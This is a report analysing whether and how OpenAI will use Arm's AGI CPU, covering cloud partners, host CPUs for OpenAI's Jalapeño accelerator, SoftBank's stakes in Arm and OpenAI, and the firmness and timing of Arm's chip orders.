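OpenAI rents much of its computing. In December 2025 it was still making its Nvidia purchases through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* (2025) also lists Google Cloud as a supplier and describes a plan with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity. Amazon agreed to provide OpenAI with servers that use Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips for seven years, according to a headline in Wccftech's *OpenAI Develops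 Its First “In-House” AI Chip*.

Partners may own hardware that OpenAI designed. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their accelerator, Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom would deliver the racks to sites run by OpenAI or by its cloud partners. The Decoder later reported that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips.

OpenAI could therefore deploy the AGI CPU without buying one. A cloud company might buy the servers and reserve them for OpenAI under a long contract, or it might offer them to everyone and let OpenAI rent as many as it needs. Arm's partners would sell the same number of servers either way, but OpenAI would be much less committed if it rented by the hour, because it could leave whenever something cheaper appeared.

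Arm's customer list could also include two companies for a single order. If Oracle bought 50,000 chips and rented them all to OpenAI, Arm could name both as customers.

The owner of a data center may have its own preferences too. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would each normally rather install their own Arm-based CPUs than buy finished ones from Arm. OpenAI could use AGI CPUs in the 48-megawatt CPU and storage building that Microsoft built for it at Fairwater, but Microsoft has a good reason to install its own Cobalt CPUs there instead. At 600 watts per chip, the allowance in Arm's air-cooled rack, the building could power at most 80,000 AGI CPUs, and fewer after accounting for storage.

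A cloud company takes less risk with a CPU than with a specialised accelerator. If OpenAI left, the company could rent its Arm servers to a bank or an online shop, but it would have a much harder time finding another customer for chips built for OpenAI's models.

### Oracle as a possible route

Oracle is the most obvious candidate to own AGI CPUs on OpenAI's behalf. It is the only cloud company above without its own Arm-based CPU, and the only one that has joined Arm's list of customers. A 4.5-gigawatt project would need a lot of CPUs.

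However, there is no public link between Oracle's interest in the chip and its work for OpenAI. In the June announcement, Awad listed OpenAI as an existing customer and welcomed Oracle separately. Oracle executive Mahesh Thiagarajan cited Uber as a customer already using Oracle's Arm-based servers. He hoped the new chip would help Oracle's customers run agents, but didn't single out OpenAI.

Oracle had also committed only to exploring the chip, so it might stop after testing a few racks. If it bought in volume, it might put the servers in its ordinary cloud regions rather than at the sites it is building for OpenAI. Oracle also plans to deploy Nvidia's Vera, which gives it another Arm-based CPU to offer.

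### Nvidia and AMD racks come with CPUs

By October 2025, OpenAI had announced plans for up to 26 gigawatts of accelerators: 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 10 of its own design. In December, Nvidia's chief financial officer confirmed that the Nvidia agreement was still not final.

Most of this hardware already includes a CPU. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 combine its GPUs with the Grace CPU, its Vera Rubin racks include Vera, and AMD's Helios racks include Venice. If OpenAI takes all its Nvidia and AMD capacity in such racks, Arm's chip will not be the head node for 16 of the 26 gigawatts.

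AMD reported in July that OpenAI had been working with Helios systems for several months. OpenAI expected to start deploying them through several partners in the second half of 2026 and to speed up deployment during 2027. Like Meta, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it reaches deployment milestones, which gives it a financial incentive to continue.

OpenAI could end up using the AGI CPU inside a Cerebras system. In August, Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, named Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as part of OpenAI's computing supply (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Cerebras is also an AGI CPU customer, and Feldman's launch statement described CPUs directing data and networking next to its accelerators. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and OpenAI would hardly need to be on Arm's customer list if it used the chip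 only through Cerebras.

| Hardware | CPU | Opening for the AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Grace | Separate CPU racks only |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Vera | Separate CPU racks only |
| AMD Helios | EPYC Venice | Separate CPU racks only |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | EPYC Turin at first | Later host racks |
| Cerebras systems | Not disclosed | Possible, through Cerebras |
| Servers for agents and other services | At least some EPYC | The widest opening |

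Awad wrote in June that OpenAI was among the companies deploying Vera. The passage was about CPUs and accelerators working together in integrated racks, so OpenAI probably uses Vera mainly as the head node for Nvidia's GPUs, a job the AGI CPU might otherwise have done.

### Jalapeño and its hosts

OpenAI's own accelerator looked like the best opportunity for an Arm head node, because OpenAI could choose the CPU. OpenAI announced the accelerator project with Broadcom in October 2025, saying Broadcom would start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish the planned 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). It introduced the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June (OpenAI, 2026).

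Jalapeño is for inference, or running finished models rather than training them. At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's GB200 on the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Jalapeño's peak output per kilowatt was about 1.9 times the GB200's, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Up to 2,048 of the chips can work as one system.

Axios reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote in June that the first servers would come online by the end of the year. Some were running by early October, when Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the host CPU was AMD's, from the same generation as the chip Arm chose for its October comparison.

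Ho called the choice "pragmatic". According to Sina's *OpenAI自研Jalapeño ASIC量产部署，因“务实”选择AMD Turin主机* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he said Turin was fast enough for everything Jalapeño needed, and OpenAI's partners already knew the platform well, which helped them deploy it sooner. The team wanted to take risks only on the accelerator's speed and cost.

Ho also said that Nvidia's standalone Vera was "a little bit behind" in maturity. That objection would apply at least as strongly to the AGI CPU, which Arm was still preparing to ship in July. OpenAI sent Jalapeño's design to the factory in late 2025 and had Codex running on the chip in early 2026, about when Arm launched its CPU. Working that quickly, the team had little reason to wait for another new processor.

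So the choice of AMD reflects timing more than whether Arm's chip is good enough. ServeTheHome describes a Jalapeño system as a pair of racks, one for the hosts and one for the accelerators, so OpenAI could in principle switch to Arm later by replacing the host rack, without redesigning the accelerator. Its engineers would still have to adapt the drivers and test the combination. Memory shouldn't be an obstacle, since Sina reports 1.5 terabytes for each Turin host and the AGI CPU supports up to 6.

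Switching from an AMD CPU to Arm's would save some power, though perhaps not much. Each Jalapeño accelerator uses up to 700 watts. If one 500-watt AMD CPU served four of them, it would add 125 watts per accelerator. A 300-watt Arm CPU would add 75, reducing the combined power from 825 watts to 775, or about 6%. OpenAI's published comparisons wouldn't show this saving, because they count only the power of the accelerator package. A 6% saving is still worth having on a gigawatt site, but an engineer could reasonably decide that it doesn't justify delaying the first deployment.

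The host CPU may also do less work than in other AI servers. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes a design that keeps the whole inference loop on the accelerator. Fewer handovers to the CPU would let OpenAI use fewer or slower host CPUs, and would give it less reason to replace one that already works.

OpenAI is developing a second generation of Jalapeño and planning a third. The move to a new generation would be a natural time to reconsider its choice of CPU, and by then the AGI CPU or its successor would have a track record in other companies' data centers.

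### The companion CPU reported in 2025

As early as October 2025, The Information cited three people close to Arm as saying that OpenAI was talking with Arm about using an Arm-designed CPU with OpenAI's AI chip. One of them said Arm hoped OpenAI would also use the CPU with accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. SoftBank, which controls Arm and has invested heavily in OpenAI, stood to benefit.

The story became more definite as other outlets repeated it. Tom's Hardware's *Arm developing custom CPU for OpenAI's in-house accelerator* described a custom CPU in development, whereas earlier coverage had described talks about a CPU. The custom CPU would support 10 gigawatts of computing. The article also cited an estimate that the programme could bring in billions of dollars.

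That estimate is possible on generous assumptions. If Jalapeño chips used half the power of a 10-gigawatt programme, there would be about 7 million of them. With one CPU for every two to six accelerators, OpenAI would need 1.2 to 3.6 million CPUs. At the $1,000 per chip in Child's simplified example, Arm would receive $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion over several years. But Arm would need to supply the CPUs for nearly every host, and AMD is already the supplier for the first ones.

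Several facts suggest that the AGI CPU is the chip in those reports. Arm launched it only five months later, and a new server CPU takes far longer than that to develop, so the design must have been nearly finished when the talks took place. The chip connects to accelerators from any maker, which it would need to do to meet Arm's reported hopes. The Next Platform described OpenAI as right behind Meta in asking for a finished chip, and Haas later associated OpenAI with head nodes.

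"Custom" is a poor description of the AGI CPU, because Arm sells it to many companies and none of its three versions has a feature publicly linked to OpenAI. Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas praised the chip in Arm's collection of partner statements, but didn't mention OpenAI or the two companies' joint accelerator. Arm and OpenAI may also have discussed a separate design that they never announced or that is still in development.

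The simplest explanation is that the talks were about the AGI CPU, and that the word "custom" came from an imprecise retelling. If so, OpenAI became a customer but had not paired the CPU with its accelerator by October 2026.

### Racks for agents

OpenAI can choose CPUs more freely for the remaining servers, which run agents and its other software, because these CPUs don't have to match a particular accelerator. Ramirez gives the example of the cloud company Verda, which plans to run AGI CPUs beside Nvidia systems that already have their own Arm-based CPUs. OpenAI, or a company that hosts its hardware, could do the same.

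AMD has a lead at OpenAI as well. In September, *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC* (Downing, 2026) reported benchmark results that appear to come from the machines behind dots, a new OpenAI agent. They show virtual machines with nine cores and almost 10 gigabytes of memory each. The newest scored about six times as high as Meta's Muse on the multi-core test. The evidence is indirect, and one widely shared result dates from four days before the launch, so OpenAI may have changed the configuration since.

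If the figures are right, an AGI CPU has room for 15 such machines if each gets its own cores. A 128-core EPYC has room for 14, or 28 if the nine "cores" are threads. OpenAI could fit in many more by letting agents share cores. Nine cores per agent is far more than Malhotra's estimate of one or two agents per core, and a product with millions of users would need a huge number of CPUs if each agent got about nine cores.

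Codex is a less certain match than dots because some customers may want it to build and test software for x86 servers. OpenAI could keep those jobs on AMD or Intel chips and move its own services to Arm.

Nvidia is competing for the same racks. Its Vera CPU Rack, which Tom's Hardware described as part of Nvidia's entry into direct CPU sales, holds 256 liquid-cooled Vera chips, or 22,528 cores. Supermicro's largest AGI CPU rack holds about twice as many cores, but with less memory bandwidth per core. OpenAI already deploys Vera in some form, so its engineers will know the chip's software and faults. Ho's remark about maturity suggests Arm has a chance to win this work, but only if its chip is ready before Vera catches up.

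## Do SoftBank's ties to Arm and OpenAI change what OpenAI's choice shows?

OpenAI's choice is harder to interpret than an unconnected buyer's because SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, controls Arm and is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A buyer with no ties to Arm would most likely have chosen its CPU after comparing it with AMD's and Intel's and preferring it. OpenAI may have chosen the chip on its merits, to please an investor, or for both reasons.

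An invented example shows how much a shared investor could weaken the evidence from a customer's choice. Suppose an unrelated company has a 60% chance of becoming a customer if the chip is competitive and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who initially thinks the chip is as likely to be competitive as not should become 75% confident that it is when the company signs up. If encouragement from a shared investor raises the two chances to 70% and 50%, that person should become only 58% confident.

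### What SoftBank owns

SoftBank kept about 90% of Arm when Arm went public in 2023. Arm's management said in February 2026 that SoftBank did not intend to sell, according to StatementDog's *Arm Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), its report for April to June, describes SoftBank as the controlling shareholder and lists as a risk that SoftBank's interests may conflict with those of other shareholders. For example, if AGI CPUs were scarce, SoftBank might want Arm to reserve them for OpenAI even if another customer would pay more.

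SoftBank has far less power over OpenAI than over Arm. It invested $7.5 billion in OpenAI in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). On 27 February 2026, less than four weeks before Arm launched the CPU, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts the resulting total at $64.6 billion and the stake at about 13%.

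SoftBank's stake in OpenAI grew by only two percentage points, from 11% to 13%, because other companies were investing too. OpenAI secured $122 billion in the round, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company, while the new shares diluted its existing 11% to about 9.4%.

A 13% shareholder can expect OpenAI's managers to listen but can't give them orders. Microsoft held a larger stake, 27%, before the 2026 funding round, according to Fintool.

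SoftBank and OpenAI also lead Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI. SoftBank is responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. When they announced the project in January 2025, they named Arm as one of the first technology partners. Outlook Business' *SoftBank Completes $41 Bn OpenAI Investment, Takes Roughly 11% Stake* puts the project at $500 billion and says SoftBank's 2025 investment would speed it up. eWeek's *SoftBank Completes $40B OpenAI Deal After Months of Buildup* reports that SoftBank also agreed to buy DigitalBridge, a data center investor, for about $4 billion. SoftBank therefore has influence over some of the data centers where OpenAI could use Arm's chip, although nobody has announced AGI CPUs for a Stargate site.

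In November 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which designs Arm-based server CPUs. Ampere agreed in March 2026 to do development work for Arm. The work cost Arm $5 million from April to June, less than 1% of Arm's research and development spending, so Ampere has probably contributed little to the AGI CPU so far. It could do more on later generations.

### What SoftBank pays Arm

SoftBank owns Arm and is also one of its largest customers. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists SoftBank among the five customers that together accounted for 57% of revenue. The agreement between the two companies covers technology licensing and design services.

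| Quarter | Revenue from SoftBank | Arm's licence and other revenue | SoftBank's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $126 million | $468 million | 27% |
| July–September 2025 | $178 million | $515 million | 35% |
| October–December 2025 | $200 million | $505 million | 40% |
| April–June 2026 | $193 million | $574 million | 34% |
| July–September 2026 | $209 million | $773 million | 27% |

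The $178 million covered only part of a quarter's work, according to MarketBeat, so the agreement has steadily brought in about $200 million a quarter since late 2025. Arm expected that rate to continue.

These payments matter when outsiders judge Arm's growth, because SoftBank, Arm's parent, accounted for $67 million, or 63%, of the $106 million increase in licence revenue between the spring quarters of 2025 and 2026. *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) reports record revenue for the next quarter, with most of the gain from licensing. SoftBank's share was much smaller that quarter, at about $31 million of the $258 million increase in licence revenue, by the figures in the table.

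Arm also records some revenue from SoftBank well before it can bill for it. At the end of June, it had $576 million of unbilled revenue from a SoftBank affiliate, about three times the agreement's revenue for that quarter.

It is unclear what the work consists of, because the *Form 6-K* describes it broadly as technical consultancy and advice on possible transactions, partnerships and licences involving SoftBank or its affiliates. Arm reports the money as licence and other revenue, so it isn't payment for OpenAI's CPUs. At the $1,000 per chip in Child's example, OpenAI would have to buy almost 200,000 AGI CPUs a quarter to bring Arm as much revenue as SoftBank does.

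### Reasons to suspect influence

The best evidence of a connection comes from Haas, who runs Arm and sits on SoftBank's board. In Arm's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November, he cited his board seat, Arm's "heavy involvement" with Stargate and "regular dialogue with OpenAI" as reasons he understood the market so well. When an analyst asked about the rise in revenue from related companies, Haas said the work of the "SoftBank family of companies" gave Arm huge opportunities to supply technology for data centers.

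Most companies selling their first chip would find it harder to get OpenAI's attention. But Haas was describing access, not pressure to buy. A supplier that gets a meeting through its owner may still have to win the order on price and performance.

OpenAI also had a good reason to do SoftBank a small favour, because it was waiting for SoftBank's money at two important moments. When The Information reported on OpenAI's talks with Arm in October 2025, SoftBank had yet to pay the $22.5 billion. When Arm named OpenAI as a customer on 24 March 2026, SoftBank had yet to pay any of the new $30 billion. Three days later, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion loan, mainly for this investment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the first $10 billion on 1 April, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of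 Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. SoftBank had already signed a definitive agreement to invest, subject to what it called customary closing conditions, so it couldn't easily have withheld the $30 billion if OpenAI had declined to endorse the CPU. OpenAI also raises money so often that almost any announcement it makes will fall close to a funding payment.

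SoftBank would have gained more from the endorsement than from the sale. Arm had 1,068 million shares at the end of June. It valued most of the share awards it granted that quarter at about $208 each, which implies a company worth about $220 billion. A 1% rise in the share price would add about $2 billion to the value of a 90% stake. An order for 100,000 chips at $1,000 each would bring Arm only $30 million to $40 million in gross profit at the initial margins it expects. Haas has a similar incentive because Arm has granted him 425,000 share units that pay out only if its market value reaches certain levels by March 2031, though the award still needed shareholders' approval in July.

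If SoftBank did encourage OpenAI, that more likely affected whether OpenAI was listed as a customer than how many chips it uses. A company that was willing to help but not ready to commit would probably say something like Katti's three sentences at the launch, but so would a company that liked an unfinished product and wanted to test it first.

### Reasons to doubt it

SoftBank would be taking a foolish risk if it pushed OpenAI to use a bad chip. Suppose OpenAI bought 100,000 AGI CPUs and paid $100 too much for each. SoftBank would gain about $9 million through its 90% stake in Arm and lose $1.3 million through its 13% stake in OpenAI. But if slow or unreliable servers reduced OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by just 0.1%, SoftBank would lose about $111 million.

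SoftBank's results depend heavily on OpenAI's valuation. Its quarterly profit rose to $11.6 billion, which Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) attributes to gains on OpenAI. The article also describes SoftBank's growing reliance on the company. SoftBank needs OpenAI to do well at least as much as OpenAI needs its support.

OpenAI has other investors with CPUs to sell. Newtalk lists Amazon and Nvidia alongside SoftBank as the main investors in the 2026 round. OpenAI can't give the same job to all of them, and favouring SoftBank could annoy a larger supplier. OpenAI's other choices are also harder to interpret, because nearly all of its large chip suppliers have some financial tie to it. Nvidia's investment might have influenced OpenAI's use of Vera, and OpenAI's purchases from AMD come with rights to AMD shares.

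OpenAI's choice of host CPU for Jalapeño is the closest thing to a test of SoftBank's influence. OpenAI chose AMD's CPU, so SoftBank's ties weren't enough to make it wait for Arm's. But the AGI CPU was barely available at the time, so even a very loyal customer couldn't have deployed it in quantity. A choice between finished chips for a later generation of Jalapeño would be better evidence.

The CPU shortage also gives OpenAI an ordinary reason to want another supplier, even if Arm's chip is only as good as AMD's. Meta's decision is good evidence that a large buyer could want this CPU without encouragement from SoftBank, because Meta made a deeper commitment to the chip than OpenAI did and SoftBank has no comparable stake in Meta. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which has different software and joined after Meta had helped shape the product.

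The filings, earnings calls and investment announcements show that SoftBank had a motive and plenty of opportunity to influence OpenAI's choice, but not that it did so. Most plausibly, OpenAI had its own reasons to consider the chip, while its ties to SoftBank made the first conversations easier and may have made it more willing to be named early as a customer. If so, OpenAI's presence on the launch list deserves less weight than an equally expert but unrelated buyer's would. A large repeat order would deserve more, particularly now that SoftBank has no payments left to make under the February agreement. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that SoftBank made the last one on 1 October.

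### Is this a circular deal?

In a circular deal, a supplier or investor gives money to a customer, which then spends some of it on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that uses the money to buy $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the customer, but no money has come from anyone else. The sales are real, and the AI company may later earn enough from its users to justify them. Until it does, the sales are poor evidence of demand that could last without the chipmaker's money.

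OpenAI's relationship with Nvidia fits this description fairly well, since Nvidia is a major investor in OpenAI and OpenAI spends huge amounts on Nvidia's GPUs. The connection through Arm is less direct. SoftBank invests in OpenAI, OpenAI or its cloud partner buys servers, the server maker pays Arm for the CPUs, and SoftBank benefits as Arm's owner. At each step, most of the money goes to someone else. Power, buildings, accelerators and memory all cost far more than Arm's CPUs.

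If OpenAI spent 1% of SoftBank's latest $30 billion investment on AGI CPUs, Arm would receive $300 million. SoftBank would hardly invest $30 billion in OpenAI to win Arm such a small order. But $300 million would be about 6% of Arm's $4.9 billion revenue in the year to March 2026, and a large share of a new product's sales. The circular-deal argument therefore only weakly explains why SoftBank invested in OpenAI, but it is a fair reason to ask how much of Arm's early chip revenue comes from companies that SoftBank owns or has invested in. Arm hasn't published that figure.

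SoftBank's direct payments to its subsidiary Arm, about $200 million a quarter, are a clearer example. Investors see the money as part of Arm's growth. The designs and services SoftBank buys may well be worth the price, but SoftBank has interests on both sides of the contract.

Circular deals also tie companies' fortunes together, and Arm risks losing more than OpenAI's likely orders. SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares for about $5.8 billion to help pay for its AI investments, eWeek reports. In September 2026 it raised $11.1 billion for OpenAI in what Newtalk describes as the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. According to 每经网, it has since repaid what it borrowed under the bridge loan for the investment, but the bonds are still outstanding. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, SoftBank might need to cut its spending on Arm's services, which made up about 15% of Arm's revenue in the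 summer quarter, to save cash. It might also have to reconsider its plan to keep all its Arm shares.

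## How firm are the orders, and when do the chips arrive?

By November 2026 Arm held purchase orders for its CPU from several customers but had not started commercial deliveries. It doesn't publish figures by customer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the business comes from Meta or OpenAI.

### The steps of a chip sale

Suppose a cloud company is interested in 10,000 chips. One of its executives may praise the chip at a launch event, which commits the company to nothing. If the company later tells Arm how many chips it expects to need over the next two years, Arm can count that forecast as demand, but the company can still change its mind. A purchase order is firmer because it normally sets a quantity, a price and a delivery date, although many contracts let the buyer postpone or cancel on certain terms. Arm also has to reserve manufacturing capacity, sometimes before it has an order.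 Arm can record the sale as revenue once the customer has received the chips and taken ownership.

News reports often don't distinguish between these steps. In May 2026, Arm (2026) reported more than $2 billion of "customer demand", but Tom's Hardware's *Arm's $2 billion in AGI CPU sales are still not enough* (2026) reported that orders had doubled to that amount. 财联社's *Arm业绩指引双双超预期 AI算力需求拉动授权收入翻倍* (2026) also described the earlier $1 billion figure as orders. In March, Child had told investors only that Arm had "line of sight" to more than $1 billion of demand.

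According to Arm's transcript of the launch-day session with investors, Haas said that every customer whose logo Arm had shown, including Meta and OpenAI, was one "we are going to have backlog from", meaning unfilled orders. He added that none of them was merely evaluating the chip. Because he used the future tense, it is unclear whether Meta or OpenAI had signed an order by then. An analyst later asked whether the customers' commitments included minimum quantities and whether volumes and prices were fixed. Haas gave no terms, but replied that Child would not have let him show numbers Child wasn't confident in.

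| Step | Arm's customers as a group | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | More than 50 companies | Yes | Yes |
| Stated demand | More than $2 billion | Almost certainly included | Probably included |
| Purchase order | Several unnamed customers | Likely | Unknown |
| Secured supply | Enough for $1 billion, with more being arranged | No share published | No share published |
| Early units received | Several unnamed customers | Likely | Unknown |
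| Commercial delivery | Due January–March 2027 | Not yet | Not yet |

Meta is further along than OpenAI because it helped develop the chip and has planned later versions with Arm. Awad told investors that customers had committed to the first two generations and were helping to define the third. He cited Meta's partnership as one example and said there were others. For OpenAI, the best evidence since the launch is Arm's May statement that OpenAI was integrating the CPU alongside accelerators. That takes engineering work, so OpenAI had probably done more than endorse the chip, but a company can do that work on a few test machines without placing a large order.

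### From $1 billion to $2 billion

Arm's forecasts cover its fiscal years 2027 and 2028, which run from April 2026 to March 2028. In March, Child expected the vast majority of the first $1 billion to arrive in fiscal 2028.

Six weeks later demand had doubled, but Arm didn't raise its revenue forecast. Futurum Group's *Arm Q4 FY 2026* attributes the unchanged forecast to limits on wafers, memory, packaging and testing. Haas said Arm had supply for $1 billion of the demand and was working on the rest. Investors were not satisfied, and the shares fell 5.6% before the market opened the next day (Quartz, 2026).

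In July, Arm (2026) announced that it had delivered initial product to multiple customers and secured the manufacturing capacity for $1 billion. The news about capacity added little, since Eric Hayes, Arm's head of operations, had told investors in March that supply was "locked up very well" for the start of production, and Haas had said much the same in May. The deliveries were better evidence of progress, but the units were probably for testing and preparing software, since Arm still described its first commercial deliveries as months away.

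In September, Haas told the television host Jim Cramer that he was much more confident of reaching $2 billion or more than he had been in July, according to 智通财经's *CPU文艺复兴”正在上演! Arm(ARM.US)更有信心兑现20亿美元展望，AI智能体掀起CPU需求巨浪* (2026). Holloway's *Arm CEO* (2026) summarizes him as saying that supply, not demand, is limiting chip revenue.

Arm reported the purchase orders in its November letter to shareholders. 凤凰网科技's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026) reports that they came from multiple customers and extended into calendar 2027. AlphaSense says they extend through calendar 2027, which would cover the first three quarters of fiscal 2028. Arm also said it was more confident of revenue of up to $2 billion over the two fiscal years.

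The demand figure hardly moved between May and November, but some customers turned their forecasts into orders. Quartr's *Arm Q2 2027 earnings summary* describes demand as "converting to purchase orders". Arm has not published the total value of those orders, and its wording would fit $400 million as well as $1.8 billion. "Up to $2 billion" is also a ceiling, so revenue of $1.2 billion would be consistent with it.

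A shortage can make demand look larger than it is. A company that needs 100,000 CPUs but doubts any one supplier can deliver them may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers and cancel whichever order would arrive later. Nothing public suggests that Arm's customers have done this, but Meta is also buying CPUs from AMD and Nvidia and renting them from Amazon, so it could do without some of Arm's if supply improved. A cancellation penalty would reduce this risk, but Arm hasn't disclosed whether its orders include one.

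Some of the new demand comes from China, where Arm had no customers to announce in March. Haas said then that, as he understood US export rules, the chip would not trigger them. A change in the rules could remove this demand without affecting Meta or OpenAI, and might free some chips for them.

### Why Arm can't simply make more

TSMC makes the chiplets on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies. Another supplier provides substrates, the small boards that connect the chiplets to each other and to the rest of the server. Every finished CPU then needs time on expensive test equipment. A shortage at any step limits total output. If Arm had wafers for a million CPUs, substrates for 800,000 and test time for 600,000, it could deliver only 600,000.

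Memory limits what customers can do with the chips they receive. Using all 12 memory channels takes at least 12 modules per CPU, so a million CPUs would need at least 12 million modules. In March, Child called memory shortages Arm's biggest challenge, ahead of finding customers. A buyer that can't get modules has little reason to accept CPUs it can't use.

Arm was more relaxed about the rest of the supply chain in March, when Hayes said the quantities were small for its suppliers and therefore easy to provide. In July an analyst asked why Arm couldn't find another $1 billion of supply in a market of about $50 billion. Haas answered that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million more, and that CPU makers with their own factories couldn't meet demand either. Hayes was talking about the first $1 billion, so the two statements don't quite conflict, but Arm clearly found the second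 billion much harder to secure.

AMD has an advantage in securing supply. On the November call, Arm acknowledged AMD's longer history, established supplier relationships and purchases of manufacturing capacity. Suppliers with limited capacity may well favour long-standing customers.

Scarcity also gives Arm some choice about whom to supply. In July, Child said Arm was "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms" as it looked for more capacity. He didn't explain, but a company in this position can favour buyers that pay more, order earlier or accept stricter terms. As lead partner, Meta probably has a strong claim on early chips, but OpenAI's claim is less clear.

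### Are the chips late?

In its launch release, Arm promised wider availability in the second half of 2026. It now expects its first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027. This looks like a delay of up to three months, though Arm's other statements make the delay less certain.

On launch day, Awad told investors that Arm was already sending out samples and would start production "by the end of this year". If production starts in the last weeks of 2026, the first large deliveries can easily fall in early 2027. By May, Arm expected its first production sales in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 (January to March 2027), according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. In November, Arm gave the same quarter and described deliveries as on track.

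In July, Child said shipping would begin "at the end of this year", which Wang reported as the end of calendar 2026. But management used "Q4 of this year" in the fiscal sense on the same call, so Child may have meant the end of the fiscal year, in March. Dolphin Research's *ARM (Trans): AI CPU to begin contributing revenue* (2026) likewise forecast the first revenue by the end of the fiscal year.

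"Availability" could also mean that customers can place an order, and by May they could order systems from Arm's four server partners. Arm would then have kept its launch promise, but that is a generous reading if a customer expected racks in December. According to the sources, volume deliveries will come later than the launch release suggested. The sources don't show that Arm postponed an announced delivery date, since the one it gave in May hasn't changed.

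Arm's guidance for October to December 2026 implies almost no chip sales. The company expected about $1.54 billion of revenue, and its growth forecasts work out to roughly $765 million from licences and $755 million from royalties, or $1.52 billion together. Management said any chip shipments in that quarter would not be significant.

Tom's Hardware reported that Arm expected to ship $90 million to $100 million of the CPUs in "Q4 2026". Given the rest of the timetable, this most likely means the fiscal quarter ending in March 2027. If Arm meets that figure, it will need about $1.9 billion over the following four quarters to reach $2 billion in total, an average of $475 million a quarter, or about five times the sales expected in the quarter ending in March.

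Investors may not see those first sales separately. Child plans to report chip revenue on its own line once it reaches 10% of Arm's total, which he expects in fiscal 2028. Arm has promised a more detailed forecast with its next quarterly results, early in 2027. SoftBank pays Arm about $200 million a quarter for work that, Child told investors in March, addressed possible demand for accelerated computing at Stargate and was separate from the CPU.

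### How many chips would $2 billion buy?

Arm hasn't published a price list, but one of its executives gave a rough price at the March session. The transcript identifies him as Drew Henry, who runs Arm's robotics and automotive business. He put the price of comparable x86 chips at "just shy of $2,000" and said Arm's was probably not far from that. Prices would vary with each customer's volume and circumstances.

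Dean McCarron of Mercury Research, which tracks the CPU market, suggested a price of about $1,250 per chip to Tom's Hardware. He based this on average 2025 prices of about $1,325 for AMD's EPYC and $1,125 for Intel's comparable Xeons. Those averages include smaller, cheaper processors, so $1,250 may be too low for a 136-core chip. But most of the volume goes to hyperscalers, which get large discounts for buying hundreds of thousands of chips at a time. Those discounts keep average prices far below the $10,000 or more that a large server CPU might otherwise cost.

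The table illustrates what $2 billion could mean at both prices, assuming every chip goes into Supermicro's densest rack (336 CPUs, 200 kilowatts).

| Assumed price | Chips | Racks | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 million | About 3,000 | About 600 MW |
| $1,250 | 1.6 million | About 4,800 | About 950 MW |

At $2,000, Arm would receive twice as much per chip as in Child's simplified example.

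McCarron spread the 1.6 million chips over eight quarters, which gives 200,000 a quarter, or about 4% of the average number of EPYC and Xeon processors that AMD and Intel sold per quarter in 2025. But Arm expects no significant shipments in the first three of those quarters, so it would have to deliver 320,000 a quarter over the remaining five, or more than 6% of the 2025 rate. At the higher price of $2,000 each, it would need to deliver 200,000 a quarter, so McCarron's 4% is a reasonable estimate only at that price.

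Meta could be a large customer for Arm without spending much by its own standards. If it bought half of the first $1 billion of chips at $2,000 each, it would get 250,000 CPUs with up to 34 million cores, in the same range as the "tens of millions" of Graviton cores it is renting from Amazon. The $500 million would be less than 0.4% of its planned capital spending for 2026. If Meta pays less as lead partner, Arm would need to supply more chips to reach its revenue target.

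The range for OpenAI is much wider. At this price, the chips for the million Codex sandboxes in the earlier example would cost only about $15 million. Under the earlier assumptions, supplying nearly all the hosts for 10 gigawatts of Jalapeño accelerators would take at least 1.2 million chips. Those would cost at least $2.4 billion, more than Arm hopes to sell to all its customers by March 2028, so Arm can't have counted on supplying the whole Jalapeño programme by then.

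### Margins and the $15 billion forecast

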